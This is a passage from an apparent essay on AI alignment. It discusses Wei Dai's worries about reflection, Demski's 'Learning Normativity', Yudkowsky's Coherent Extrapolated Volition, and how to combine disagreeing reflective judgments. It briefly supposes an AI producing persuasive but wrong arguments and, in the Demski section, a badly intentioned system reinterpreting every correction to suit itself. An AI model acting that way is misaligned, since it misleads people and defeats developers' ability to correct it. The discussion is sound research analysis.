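The computer scientist Wei Dai has a more practical worry about reflection. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and badly in many of the situations around it. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could take people outside that range by giving them power faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or by producing extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. If it searched for what people want most, it might in effect be searching for inputs on which their judgment fails.

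One reader replied that instinct guards against the dangers of reflection, since a grand theory may recommend killing a whole class of people, but most people instinctively feel that this is wrong. Dai answered with a case for which instinct is unprepared, in which a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off after saving its state? Does it matter if she never intends to restart it, or if another copy with identical creatures is running on the same machine? Leaving everything running isn't necessarily safe either, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested that instinct and explicit reasoning might check each other, though both can err in the same direction.

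Rohin Shah thought people using explicit reasoning should often notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and pointed out that such reasoning has worked far outside the environment in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that people with enough time and friendly company might eventually reach correct judgments, but thought perhaps only a small fraction would. He expected people to be wrong often in the meantime.

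Shah's point is stronger for facts than for values. People with poor intuitions about motion could still build working aircraft, because they could learn from designs that didn't fly. A society that reaches the wrong conclusion about the creatures in the game might never encounter anything that exposes the error.

Christiano agreed with Dai that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. They disagreed mainly about how urgent the problem was and how much progress anyone could make on it. Christiano also distinguished between the people who help train an AI system and the people it later serves. Developers can select and train the first group, and design the training process to tolerate their remaining weaknesses. They can't replace the public with a group of expert reasoners, but they can study what tends to corrupt people's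 values and build AI systems that are good at helping people clarify what they want.

Dai proposed that an AI's ultimate goal might refer to what simulated people would conclude in a safe, familiar environment, with others for company. Running such a simulation would take too many resources at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If the real people became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to consult the simulated people instead. Shah had doubts about relying on people who reason about situations they haven't experienced. Christiano replied that idealized people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. This answers Shah's objection, but the simulated people would have to judge which experiences would improve their views, and the novel that turns altruists into egoists shows how hard that can be.

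### Learning with no final authority

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to avoid choosing a final judge. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he compares the problem to learning a language. Native speakers make mistakes, teachers sometimes correct things that were right, and linguists still can't write down all the rules of grammar. Each source provides a lot of evidence about correct usage but doesn't define it, yet nearly everyone learns to speak.

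Demski thinks learning the human prior would get "99% of the way" to what he wants. It would fall short because people don't fully endorse their own reactions, so a perfect imitation of their plausibility judgments would include some they would reject. He leaves open whether 99% is good enough for safety.

One remedy is to treat feedback as evidence of limited strength. Suppose a system gives a claim even odds, and a rater calls it plausible. If the system treats that rating as 4-to-1 evidence for the claim, the odds become 4 to 1, and later 20-to-1 evidence against the claim lowers them to 1 to 5. If the system treats the rating as certain, no later evidence can change its conclusion. Demski also wants a system to learn what feedback means. It might discover that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. That ambiguity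 would matter in a search for Z, because a rater who dislikes a hypothesis might score it as improbable.

A developer who can't specify good values can have a system learn them, but then has to specify how it learns. If the system learns that too, the developer has to specify how it learns to learn, and so on. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, connects this regress to the lack of any perfect measure of success, since optimizing an imperfect one amplifies its faults. He wants a single learner that accepts feedback at every level, including feedback on how it interprets feedback, so that every part can be corrected.

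Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't generalize from this kind of feedback. Suppose a network gives a weight of 0.4 each to the snow rule and a similar rule about white pixels on the left of the picture, and 0.2 to the dog rule. If a person rejects the snow rule and the network rescales the rest, the other pixel rule rises to 0.67 and the dog rule only to 0.33. The person would have wanted both pixel rules to get less weight. Demski wants the system to learn what was wrong with the rejected hypothesis and apply the lesson to similar ones.

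His proposal removes the final judge, but the outcome still depends on how the system starts. As he acknowledges, a system that begins with bad intentions could reinterpret every correction to suit itself, so it has to start out well enough for corrections to improve it. Developers would also need to see much of its reasoning to correct it. And two systems that both start out well might still interpret the same feedback differently and reach different verdicts.

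### What to do when reflections disagree

The best-known plan for acting on reflective judgment is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would predict these wishes and act on them only where they cohere, so disagreement would be a reason for restraint.

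He describes three things that make a prediction less fit to act on. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone might end up with any of several views. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the eventual wish to the person as they are now. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

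Yudkowsky also wanted to require less agreement for a veto than for a positive plan. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this wouldn't justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

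Within two days he decided that his rules for weighing agreement belonged to a possible later society and might not suit the AI's starting process. If the starting process required compromise, people would have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the basic condition that the AI acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

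Acting only on agreement works well when a decision doesn't depend on settling the exact answer. Both chemists expect more than 4 kilograms of product at 30 grams, so a factory that needs only 4 can go ahead, while one that needs 6 should run a test. But agreement becomes rare as more processes are included. If each of ten independent processes leads to approval of a good plan 95% of the time, all ten do so about 60% of the time. With 50 processes, that falls to about 8%. Somebody also has to decide which processes count. If the only requirement is that a process leads people to approve of it, brainwashing would count too, and its verdict could block a plan.

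Developers could instead combine the verdicts. Suppose three reflective versions of a person rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting picks no winner. Other rules would pick one, but the three versions might disagree about which rule to use. Combining factual priors is easier to defend, because a forecaster who gives each chemist's formula a probability of one half can correct those probabilities after one measurement. She should still keep the two predictions separate, since their average of 6.25 kilograms is a result neither chemist expects.

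Keeping options open gives people time to find more evidence or reflect further. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do this wherever humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. It is the best response to the chemists' problem if the factory can wait. It is less useful when delay does damage, as in an epidemic, or when further reflection only reinforces the views people are already forming, as in Pólya's urn.

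Any of these responses therefore requires somebody to make a choice that reflection doesn't settle. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He tries to make the choice fairer by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligent AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to include everyone's wishes and not to rely on their present opinions, and he thinks he should do the same. This rules out crude favouritism, but careful people could follow the advice and still choose different starting processes. He allows that these might lead to different end points, and doesn't mind as long as each is a good place to live.

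Carlsmith goes further and concludes that idealized selves are only advisers. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every process of idealization led to it. The chemist who prefers the line can't reject a measurement of 4.4 kilograms in the same way.
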